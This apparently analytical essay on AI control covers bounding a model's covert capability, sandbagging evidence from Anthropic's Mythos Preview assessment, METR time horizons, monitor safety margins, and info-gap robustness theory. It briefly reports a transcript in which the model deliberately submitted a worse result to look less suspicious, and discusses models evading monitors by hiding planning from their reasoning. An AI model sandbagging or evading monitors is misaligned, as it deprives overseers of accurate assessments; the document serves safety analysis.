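Anthropic's elicitation was thorough on one of the side-task tests but limited elsewhere. For that test, Anthropic searched for the prompts that gave the best results and also tried a version of the model that it had trained to refuse less. Neither raised the score significantly, which makes it less likely that the low scores were due to a poor prompt or the model's ordinary reluctance to do harmful things.

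Anthropic did not fine-tune the model on the covert tasks, although fine-tuning was the method that worked in the auditing game. A mathematics test has correct answers to train on, whereas the obvious way to train for secrecy is to reward the model for getting past a monitor, which Anthropic expected to produce unrealistically high performance. It thought a better experiment would train the secret into the model instead of putting it in the prompt.

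This also explains two of the three reasons that Anthropic gave for limited confidence:

1. The tests did not closely match the tasks of interest.
2. The secret was in the prompt, which may have made it unrealistically hard to keep.
3. Some risk of sandbagging remained, because there was no task-specific fine-tuning and because Mythos Preview did not reliably beat the older Opus 4.6 on covert abilities.

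Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that monitoring after the fact would detect the actions that most of the risk scenarios require. It was also moderately confident that a misaligned Mythos Preview could not keep its secrets through the alignment assessment.

The case against sandbagging is the weakest part of this evidence. On the side-task tests, scores had risen plausibly from one generation to the next, and Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview could have adjusted its performance to fit that trend. On the tests where Opus 4.6 outscored Mythos Preview, Anthropic doubted that Mythos Preview could devise such a well-judged strategy without leaving some trace in its reasoning. Both arguments assume that the model is poor at covert planning, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

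The argument isn't completely circular, because the evidence on opaque reasoning comes mostly from mathematics problems. A misaligned model would have little reason to fail those, so they give some independent support to the idea that complex planning would show in the model's written reasoning. But Anthropic noted that subtle sandbagging may not take much step-by-step reasoning. In one transcript from its separate sandbagging test, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good results and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. "Moderate" seems about right, and Anthropic said it was less confident on this point than it had been for earlier models.

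### When the test runs out

A test is saturated when models pass it so often that it no longer shows an upper limit. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find such a limit quickly, but could not find one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. It still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that capability tests alone could not bound the model until somebody built more hard tasks.

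METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, has the same problem. It is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the task suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are often guesses. The Decoder reported a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

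Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than fourteen months of progress. A developer who used the bottom of the interval as the bound might be planning for a model that was already a year out of date.

The intervals on METR's time horizon estimates don't include every source of error. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. A later correction of a modeling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and METR (2026) warned that modeling choices matter more as the task suite saturates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times,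 which METR had treated as exact, and this widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the absolute level of the horizons, which a bound depends on.

An hour of time horizon is also not a fixed unit of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

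A more basic objection to using the 50% horizon as a bound is that a model still succeeds on half the tasks of that length. An upper limit requires the length at which the model almost never succeeds. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates, and on such a curve the gap between these two lengths can be very large. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length that passes through those points falls to 1% only at about 200 hours. The curve is not trustworthy that far out, but treating one hour as the most the model can do would be equally rash.

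In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its suite. Models still struggled with some of the open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Tasks that models fail can again set an upper limit on what models can do, but only for the kind of judgment those tasks require. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues nevertheless write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

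### What expert judgment can replace

METR relied on expert judgment to assess Mythos 5 because the 38 tasks were not enough on their own. It considered the results consistent with the trend, took account of a little extra information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information.

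Anthropic had relied more heavily on judgment in February 2026, when it argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had said no and were a random sample of their colleagues, up to 17% of the staff could still say yes under the formula above. In its review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. This was careless in such a small sample, although using only the 15 actual answers raises the bound only slightly, to 18%.

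METR's larger objections were that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. People who use the same model at the same company can also all be wrong in the same way, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

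An experiment can replace part of such a survey. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This avoids asking people to estimate how much a model helps them, but it compares two models on one task and provides little evidence of the most that either could do.

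Giving experts better access also helps, up to a point. The assessors for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw a good deal of confidential material, most of which Anthropic then redacted from the public version. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is also a doubling, measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. The assessors' range is too wide to settle which is right.

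All of these judgments concern an ability that people can see in use. A researcher notices when a model saves a week of work, but staff would not notice when a model succeeds in hiding something. If a developer asks them whether the model can hide things from them, their answers mostly reflect how often they have caught it. Outside experts can still help by judging whether the tests were realistic and the elicitation strong enough, but they can't measure covert capability from their own experience of the model.

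## Choosing the margin

After testing, the developer has an estimate of how well the model can evade oversight and must decide how capable an adversary the safeguards should withstand. The margin is the gap between those two levels. A wider margin costs more and slows the work down.

The bound could plausibly be set at the best estimate of the model's capability, an upper confidence limit, a forecast for the end of the period of use, or the level of the strongest adversary that anyone can construct. Suppose a developer scores covert capability in points. The best estimate for the model is 50, and the 95% upper limit is 60. The developer expects the score to grow by 2 points a month over six months of use, which would take the upper limit to 72. The red team's strongest adversary, a group of skilled people who know the monitors well, scores 90.

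The monitor gives each of the agent's actions a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Scores for honest actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful actions follow a curve of the same width with mean *d*, which falls as the adversary gets better at hiding:

*d* = 4 − (*c* − 50)/20,

where *c* is the adversary's capability. To catch 95% of harmful attempts, the developer sets the threshold at *d* − 1.645. Some honest actions score above it too, and those are the false alarms. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the costs are as follows.

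| Assumed bound | *c* | False alarms a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 50 | 93 | 1 |
| 95% upper limit | 60 | 318 | 4 |
| Upper limit forecast for month six | 72 | 1,047 | 11 |
| Strongest adversary | 90 | 3,613 | 38 |

If the agent has to wait for a reviewer after each alarm, the last choice interrupts more than a third of its honest work.

Setting the bound at the best estimate takes little effort, and it may be good enough when staff can undo any harm and strengthen the monitor within a day. But if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the model has an even chance of already being above the bound. A monitor set for 50 would miss 13% of attempts by a model at 60, instead of 5%.

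With an upper confidence limit, a developer that measures poorly needs more safeguards. If better tests brought the limit down from 60 to 55, the developer would need two reviewers instead of four. The "95%" usually covers only sampling error, so it is dangerous to read it as also covering unsuitable tasks, sandbagging, or every other way the estimate could be wrong.

The argument for a forecast is that the guarantee has to hold until its last day, and the model may become more capable before then. Even if its weights stay the same, staff may give it new tools or improve its scaffold, and they may also train it further. If the developer freezes all of this, a forecast adds nothing. A developer that uses the month-six figure from the start pays for eleven reviewers long before the model requires them, but it could instead raise the bound in steps. People making forecasts are also tempted to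 assume that capability grows smoothly, when it often jumps with new models.

Building for the strongest adversary prevents the model from lowering the bound by failing tests on purpose. But the strongest adversary anyone has built may not be the strongest possible. A red team with more time, or a model that finds an attack the team missed, could score 95. Using this bound can also weaken review in practice, because reviewers who see thousands of false alarms a day and hardly ever a real attack will stop reading carefully.

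A developer can use different bounds for different actions. The forecast upper limit is a reasonable default for most work, where staff can reverse the harm. For the few actions that could do irreversible harm, assuming the strongest adversary is worth the extra false alarms. If those actions are 1% of the agent's total, the stricter threshold produces about 36 false alarms a day, which take three hours to review.

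### Turning the margin into time

A margin of 12 points is hard to judge until one knows how long it will last. The conversion is

time left = (capability withstood − capability measured) / growth per month − time to retest and respond.

In the example, the safeguards withstand 72 and the upper limit is 60. At 2 points a month, the 12-point margin would be gone in six months. Suppose that retesting takes one month, and that retuning the monitor and hiring reviewers takes two more. The developer must then start the next round of tests within three months of the measurement, not of the deployment, which may come much later.

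The subtraction makes the result sensitive to the growth rate. If the model improves by 4 points a month instead of 2, the margin lasts three months, and testing and responding take up all three, leaving no time to spare. Starting from the best estimate of 50 would have the opposite effect and suggest that the developer had eight months.

For a measure that grows by a constant percentage, such as METR's time horizon, the margin is measured in doublings. Safeguards that can withstand a model with four times the measured horizon have a margin of two doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that margin lasts eight months, or five after subtracting the same three months for testing and response.

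The calculation assumes gradual growth. A new model that scores 10 points above the old one adds five months of growth at once, so the developer has to test it before giving it the old model's access. The margin is useful for the smaller changes between these tests.

### Key sizes as bets

Cryptographers have chosen bounds of this kind in public for decades. An RSA public key contains a very large number, the product of two primes, and anyone who can factor that number can work out the private key. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so choosing a key size means betting on how much computing power attackers can get and how good their methods are.

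Cryptographers state the strength of a key in bits, where *n* bits means that the best known attack takes roughly 2^*n* steps. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit RSA key at 74 bits of strength. The usual US minimum is 112 bits, which corresponds to a 2,048-bit key. Those 38 extra bits make the key about 275 billion times as much work to break. If attackers' computing power doubled every 18 months and their methods stayed the same, they would need 57 years to close the gap.

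The public factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. It had stood at 829 bits since February 2020, set by a computation that took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). On September 3, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 (PrimePages, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number and posted both factors (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies some 1,100 GPUs running at once.

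Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, by the standard formula for the number field sieve, the best known factoring method for ordinary computers. Both researchers reached 896 bits without new mathematics, by having AI agents adapt existing software to graphics processors. A forecaster who had extended the flat record of the previous six years would have predicted no change. But a record shows only what someone has made the effort to do, so, like a model's test score, it is a lower limit on what is possible.

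The larger keys had enough margin to withstand this. The formula implies that a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as Weis's number, or roughly ten months on the same hardware, if memory isn't a limit. Weis considers such keys vulnerable to many organizations with large fleets of processors. But ordinary computers still can't break 2,048-bit keys, as *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains.

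### When an assumption is false

A bound can weaken gradually, as it does when new factoring records are set. It can also fail because people believed something false about the problem, and then extra size may help much less.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a belief of this kind. It held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *δ* is some fixed number above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a computer-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

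RSA did not depend on the hypothesis, since the number field sieve already takes fewer than exponentially many steps. But researchers soon used the refutation to attack structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of the new "post-quantum" standards, which are supposed to resist quantum computers, rely on problems about such grids. The Cryptography Incident Review Group notes in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attacks are only slightly faster than exponential.

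That assessment is mainly about a separate attack, found by Anthropic, which needs a quantum computer and is far too slow to use. The attack matters because of how its running time grows with the size of the problem. As a simplified illustration, suppose cryptographers believed that the best attack on a problem of size *n* took 2^(*n*/4) steps, and someone then found one that took *n*^(log₂ *n*). At *n* = 256, both attacks take 2^64 steps. Doubling *n* to 512 would raise the old figure to 2^128 but the new one only to 2^81, so cryptographers who expected the doubling to add 64 bits of strength would gain only 17.

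The actual standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to gain strength, so a higher level still helps. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, and recommended continuing the move to the new standards at the highest level each application can support. It also recommended hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems that let people replace a scheme quickly.

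The need for quick replacement became obvious within a week. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before the models found them. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, and the US National Security Agency and two other government offices had judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

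Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects unconfirmed reports that point to RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families in use today.

In October the US standards institute NIST published its plan for retiring the older algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan discourages their use after 2030 at every approved key size, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), and forbids it after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Including every key size makes sense because a large quantum computer would allow a different method of attack, against which a longer key would add little protection. About five weeks later, NIST (2026) announced that it would soon issue a more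 aggressive timeline, as Soghoian reports.

The formula for time left doesn't work for a false assumption, because there is no monthly growth to divide by and the margin may have been gone for years before anyone noticed. The developer can still control how long it takes to respond. The NSA's December advice therefore treated the ability to replace cryptography as equal in importance to its strength, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

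AI control faces both problems. If each version of a model hides its actions slightly better than the last, a bound of 72 instead of 60 gives the developer more time. But if the monitors rely on the model having to write down any complicated plan, and it turns out not to need to, raising the bound on a monitor that reads its reasoning would achieve little. The developer would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as permissions or checks on the finished code, and a way to keep working without the model, perhaps by going back to an older one.

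### A bound set by a regulator

In nuclear security, the bound is called the design basis threat. It describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and help from insiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets it for commercial power plants in the United States. The commission deliberately keeps it below the worst imaginable attack, reasoning that a private guard force can't reasonably be asked to fight an army and that defending the country against its enemies is the government's job.

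After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the commission raised the threat it assumes through orders in 2003 and wrote the changes into its regulations in 2007. The details are secret, but the revised threat includes attackers who are willing to die, several teams acting together, and cyberattacks. It does not include the deliberate crash of a large airliner, which the commission left mainly to other parts of the government.

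The process had a weakness that AI developers could easily repeat. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the commission for removing some weapons from its staff's draft after the industry objected. The auditors said this made the bound appear to reflect what companies thought they could defend against rather than what attackers could do. Cost is a legitimate reason to choose a lower bound, but it isn't evidence that the adversary is weaker. A developer can keep these judgments separate by publishing both its estimate of the adversary's capability and the bound it chose.

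AI developers mostly set their own bounds. They also have no equivalent of the army, an outside body that has agreed to deal with whatever exceeds the bound.

### What the EU Code and the developers require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to an outside rule on margins. The European Commission released it on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter agree to set an acceptable level of risk in advance, and to include a safety margin when they judge whether a model meets it.

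The margin must suit the risk and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out its full ability, and that someone gets around the safeguards or switches them off. The chapter sets no minimum margin or formula, so two developers could comply with very different margins.

It does mention one source of evidence that developers could use more, the accuracy of similar past assessments. Suppose a developer checks its last five capability estimates against what it later learned and finds they were too low by 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11 points. A 6-point allowance for measurement error would have been too small for two of them.

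The Code also requires developers to estimate when they will reach higher levels of risk. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, which is based mainly on the Code, provides a heading for these estimates, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". Such an estimate supplies the growth rate needed to convert the margin into time.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, contained an explicit buffer. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). It aimed to design the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. That left a factor of 1.5 for finishing the tests and responding, or about two months if effective compute grew tenfold a year. Under the 2024 version, the company would instead forecast informally whether further training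 and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. Such a forecast can account for more than compute, but outsiders can't check it as easily.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also provide a margin, since they lie below the capability levels that concern the company. The gap is wide enough only if it exceeds the model's growth over the whole period from one test until the developer has completed the next test and responded. With the numbers from the example and a test every three months, the gap must exceed 2 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 12 points. A gap of 6 points would cover only the growth between tests, and the model could pass the dangerous level while the developer was still retesting.

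Companies sometimes act on an upper limit for what a model might be able to do, without calling it a margin. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI to ChatGPT agent, though neither company had established that its model had crossed the relevant threshold for helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, and OpenAI described its decision as a precaution. The same rule would be more demanding for covert capability, because abilities are harder to rule out in a model that can hide them.

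### Why a fixed margin shrinks

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far. Anthropic still rated the risk from the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked more autonomously.

A better-aligned model can pose more risk, because harm requires the model both to attempt something and to succeed. If an older model has a 1% chance of making a harmful attempt and 2% of such attempts would succeed, the risk is 0.02%. A better-aligned successor might have only a 0.5% chance of making an attempt, but if 8% of its attempts would succeed, the risk doubles to 0.04%.

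Anthropic concluded that it had to improve its safeguards faster, not just maintain them. In the invented example, safeguards that stay at 72 lose 2 points of margin every month. To keep the margin at 12, the developer must strengthen them by 2 points a month for as long as the model keeps improving at that rate. Even that may be too little if the model also gets access to more important systems, because each successful attempt could then do more damage.

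Safeguards can also get weaker while the model gets stronger. Anthropic argued in April, in part, that no critical part of its research relied on Claude without human review or other checks for errors. It expected this protection to weaken as models became more reliable and people trusted them more. Improvements in other safeguards may make up for this, and Anthropic reported that its monitoring had improved since Claude Opus 4.6.

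If the safeguards weaken while the model improves, the developer has to add the two rates together. Suppose looser review lowers what the safeguards can withstand by 1 point a month while the model still gains 2. The margin of 12 points then lasts four months instead of six. After subtracting three months for testing and response, the developer has one month before the next round of testing must begin. Since each round takes a month, testing would take up about half the developer's time.

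## Computing how wrong the bound may be

A 12-point margin means that the safeguards still meet their requirement if the model is up to 12 points more capable than its tests indicate. That margin applies to one requirement, such as catching 95% of harmful attempts. It would be larger if the developer only needed to catch 90%, and smaller if it needed to catch 99%. The robustness curve plots the margin for every level of the requirement.

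The curve comes from info-gap decision theory. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, developed the theory for decisions in which nobody knows how likely an error of a given size is. It grew out of his work on the reliability of mechanical structures, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, and researchers have since applied it in fields including finance, medicine and conservation.

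### How robustness works

Ben-Haim starts from the best available estimate and works out how far the truth may lie from it before the outcome becomes unacceptable. The first example in his *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) is a beam of length *L* that rests on a support at each end and carries an expected load of *w* per meter. The real load may be heavier by an amount nobody knows. If it is heavier by *h* along the whole beam, the greatest bending moment (a measure of the bending force inside the beam) is (*w* + *h*)*L*²/8. The beam fails once this exceeds a critical value *M*, so the largest error it can stand is

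*ĥ* = 8*M*/*L*² − *w*.

For example, if a 4-meter beam has an expected load of 1,000 newtons per meter and a critical moment of 3,000 newton-meters, it can bear 500 newtons per meter more than expected.

The general version has three ingredients. The estimate *ũ* is the best guess at an unknown quantity *u*. Around it lies a family of sets *U*(*h*), each containing the values that *u* could take if the estimate is wrong by at most *h*. Ben-Haim calls *h* the horizon of uncertainty. *U*(0) contains only the estimate, and the sets are nested, so every value in *U*(1) is also in *U*(2). Finally, the requirement is that a loss *R*(*q*, *u*), which depends on the decision *q* as well as on *u*, stays at or below a critical value *r*. The robustness of the decision is then

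*ĥ*(*q*, *r*) = max { *h* : [max of *R*(*q*, *u*) over all *u* in *U*(*h*)] ≤ *r* }.

The robustness is the largest *h* for which the worst loss anywhere in *U*(*h*) is acceptable. To find it, one increases *h*, which widens the set, until the worst loss is no longer acceptable. If the loss is unacceptable even at the estimate itself, Ben-Haim sets the robustness to zero. None of these steps requires a probability or a largest possible error.

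*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) applies the method to a problem modeled on a site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A spill has contaminated the soil above an aquifer that supplies drinking water, and the decision is how much of the contaminant to remove. The uncertain quantity is how fast the rest will seep down, and the requirement is a legal limit on its concentration in the water. The robustness of each option is the largest fractional error in the expected seepage that would still leave the water within the limit.

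Under this definition, a measured result published as a guarantee has zero robustness. Suppose the engineer requires that the bending moment never exceed 2,000 newton-meters, which is exactly what the expected load produces. The slightest extra load then breaks the requirement. The same is true of every option held to its own predicted result, including the option with the best prediction. To gain any robustness, the engineer has to accept a worse result than the estimate predicts.

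As Ben-Haim (2011) notes in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, this rule applies only if a larger error can always make the result worse. RobotCorp's cap on the force of a robot arm would be an exception if it failed equally often however skilled the agent was. Most monitors' failure rates do depend on the agent's skill, so a developer that measures a miss rate of 0.25% and promises 0.25% has left itself no margin for error.

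Ben-Haim pairs robustness with opportuneness, the smallest error that could lead to a much better outcome than expected. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012), he acknowledges that people who work on technological safety care mainly about robustness, but suggests using opportuneness to break ties.

### Two monitoring setups

Here is an invented example. A developer has to choose between two monitoring setups, A and B. It measures the model's covert capability *c* on a scale where one unit is one model generation, and its tests put the current model at *c* = 0. The miss rate of each setup follows an S-shaped curve:

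miss rate = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*(*c* − *k*))).

The constant *k* is the capability at which the monitors miss half of all harmful attempts, and *s* determines how steeply the miss rate rises with capability. Setup A has *k* = 4 and *s* = 1.5. Setup B has *k* = 6 and *s* = 0.75. At the estimated capability, A misses 1/(1 + *e*^6), or 0.25% of attempts, and B misses 1/(1 + *e*^4.5), or 1.1%. On these results alone, A is the better choice.

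Now let the estimate be wrong by up to *h* in either direction, so that *U*(*h*) runs from −*h* to *h*. Since the miss rate rises with capability, the worst case in this set is always *c* = *h*. To find the robustness for a maximum miss rate *r*, we set the miss rate at *h* equal to *r* and solve for *h*:

*ĥ* = *k* + ln(*r*/(1 − *r*))/*s*,

or zero if this is negative. For *r* = 10%, the logarithm is −2.197, which gives 4 − 2.197/1.5 = 2.54 for A and 6 − 2.197/0.75 = 3.07 for B. For *r* = 1%, the logarithm is −4.595. A then tolerates an error of 0.94, but the formula gives −0.13 for B, which already misses more than 1% at the estimate.

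| Highest acceptable miss rate | Error A tolerates (generations) | Error B tolerates (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0 |
| 2% | 1.41 | 0.81 |
| 4.7% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 2.54 | 3.07 |
| 20% | 3.08 | 4.15 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The curves cross when 1.5(*c* − 4) = 0.75(*c* − 6), which gives *c* = 2. At that point both setups miss 1/(1 + *e*^3), or 4.7%. Beyond it, A gets worse much faster. At an error of 3 generations, A misses 18% and B misses 9.5%. At an error of 4, A misses 50% and B misses 18%.

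So the better setup depends on the highest miss rate the developer can accept. If that is, say, 2%, it should choose A. If it is 10%, perhaps because other safeguards back up the monitors, it should choose B, even though B does more than four times worse on the current model. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend this approach for decisions in general: deciding what outcome is good enough, then picking the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

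The curve also shows that raising the acceptable limit from 10% to 20% lets setup A tolerate another 0.54 generations of error and setup B another 1.08. If neither setup tolerates a large enough error at any limit the developer can accept, the developer has to improve the monitors or restrict the model further.

The formula doesn't determine what counts as large enough, so the developer has to judge. An error of two generations is less extreme than it may sound, because the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon covered more than fourteen months of progress. The developer also needs evidence about *s*, the steepness, because a test at the estimated capability shows only where each curve starts. Above the strongest adversary anyone has tested, the curves are extrapolations.

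It is safer for the developer to fix the limit before drawing the curves. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001), the decision-maker may study the curves and adjust the requirement and the choice together. That is reasonable for an investor deciding how much return to aim for, but a developer that did the same with a safety guarantee could end up with whatever limit its cheapest setup meets. The auditors suspected that something similar had happened with the threat that nuclear guards must be able to defeat.

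Adding the robustness to the estimate gives the failure capability, the adversary capability above which a stated requirement is no longer met. At a 10% limit, it is 2.54 for A and 3.07 for B. If better tests raised the estimate from 0 to 1, the robustness would fall to 1.54 for A and 2.07 for B, but the failure capabilities would not change because they depend only on the monitors and the limit.

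### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, began campaigning against the theory's use in Australia at the end of 2006. He calls it a "voodoo decision theory". His tone has probably put off some readers, but his arguments deserve attention.

*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) argues that the theory is not new, because engineers have used the same measure since about 1960 under the name "radius of stability". If every possible value of some quantity is a point on a map, and the region where the system works is shaded, the radius of stability is the radius of the largest circle around the expected value that stays inside the shaded region. Ben-Haim's robustness is the same measure, with "the requirement holds" in place of "the system works".

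Robustness is also a case of maximin, Abraham Wald's 1945 rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The proof in Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* can be described as a game. The developer names a horizon *h*, and an opponent picks the worst capability in *U*(*h*). If the requirement holds at that capability, the developer wins *h* points. Otherwise it wins nothing. With setup A and a 10% limit, naming 2.5 wins 2.5 points, but naming 3 wins nothing, because A misses 18% at a capability of 3. The developer's best choice is 2.54, which is A's robustness.

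Sniedovich's more serious complaint is that the method examines only the neighborhood of the estimate. The calculation stops at the failure nearest the estimate, so whatever happens farther out, in what he calls "No Man's Land", doesn't affect the result. Two options can have the same robustness even though one works almost everywhere in that region and the other almost nowhere. Enlarging the range of possible values doesn't change the robustness either, although it makes the situation more uncertain.

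This matters mainly when the estimate is poor, and Ben-Haim recommends the theory for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich compares the result to hunting for treasure in Australia by searching carefully around Melbourne because of a rumor, when the treasure may be in the Simpson Desert. He also shows that a slight shift in the estimate can reduce one option's robustness to zero and leave another's unchanged. In his view, the method can't determine how wrong an estimate may be, because nobody knows the true value. It only measures the safe area around a chosen point, and it could do that for any point.

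IF-IG's *What exactly is Info-Gap Decision Theory (IGDT)?*, from a website devoted to criticizing the theory, accepts the radius of stability as a measure of how well a system withstands small disturbances. The critics object to using it when the disturbance may be huge.

### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim distinguishes robustness from worst-case analysis. In *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008), he argues that limiting the damage in the worst case requires knowing how bad the worst case can be, which is often what people know least about under severe uncertainty. His own method requires people to decide which outcomes are acceptable, which they can usually do with more confidence.

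The two approaches can also lead to different choices. Suppose the developer believes that its estimate is wrong by at most 3 generations. Minimizing the worst miss rate over that range favors B, with 9.5% against 18%. But if the developer needs a miss rate of at most 2%, A is more robust, with 1.41 generations against 0.81. (Neither setup would stay below 2% if the error really were 3.)

Sniedovich answers that this compares robustness only with a version of maximin in which somebody fixes the horizon in advance. Wald's general rule also lets the decision-maker choose the horizon, as in the game above. I think Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but it makes little difference to the developer, since a special case of an old rule can still be useful.

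Ben-Haim's reply about the neighborhood of the estimate is more important. It appeared in an essay that *Risk Analysis* printed directly after Sniedovich's *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012). He wrote that a small robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, but a large one justifies it over a wide range, so the method is not confined to a neighborhood. The analyst must judge whether a given robustness is large.

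That reply is only partly convincing. A robustness of 2.54 generations is large if estimates are usually off by half a generation but small if they are often off by five. The analyst therefore needs some idea of how big the errors tend to be, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ben-Haim's best answer is a set of results he calls proxy theorems. They give conditions under which the more robust option is also the more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. In his example, an animal looking for food has one hour left before dark. Its present site yields exactly 1 unit of energy an hour. Another site probably yields 1.1, but might yield much less.

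Suppose the animal needs 0.9 units to survive the night. If it moves after 0.4 hours, it survives as long as the new site yields at least (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.83 units an hour. If it moves after 0.1 hours, the new site has to yield at least 0.89. Moving early gives more energy on average according to the estimate, 1.09 units against 1.06. But moving late is at least as likely to keep the animal alive, whatever the probabilities of the different yields, because it succeeds in every case where moving early does and in some others.

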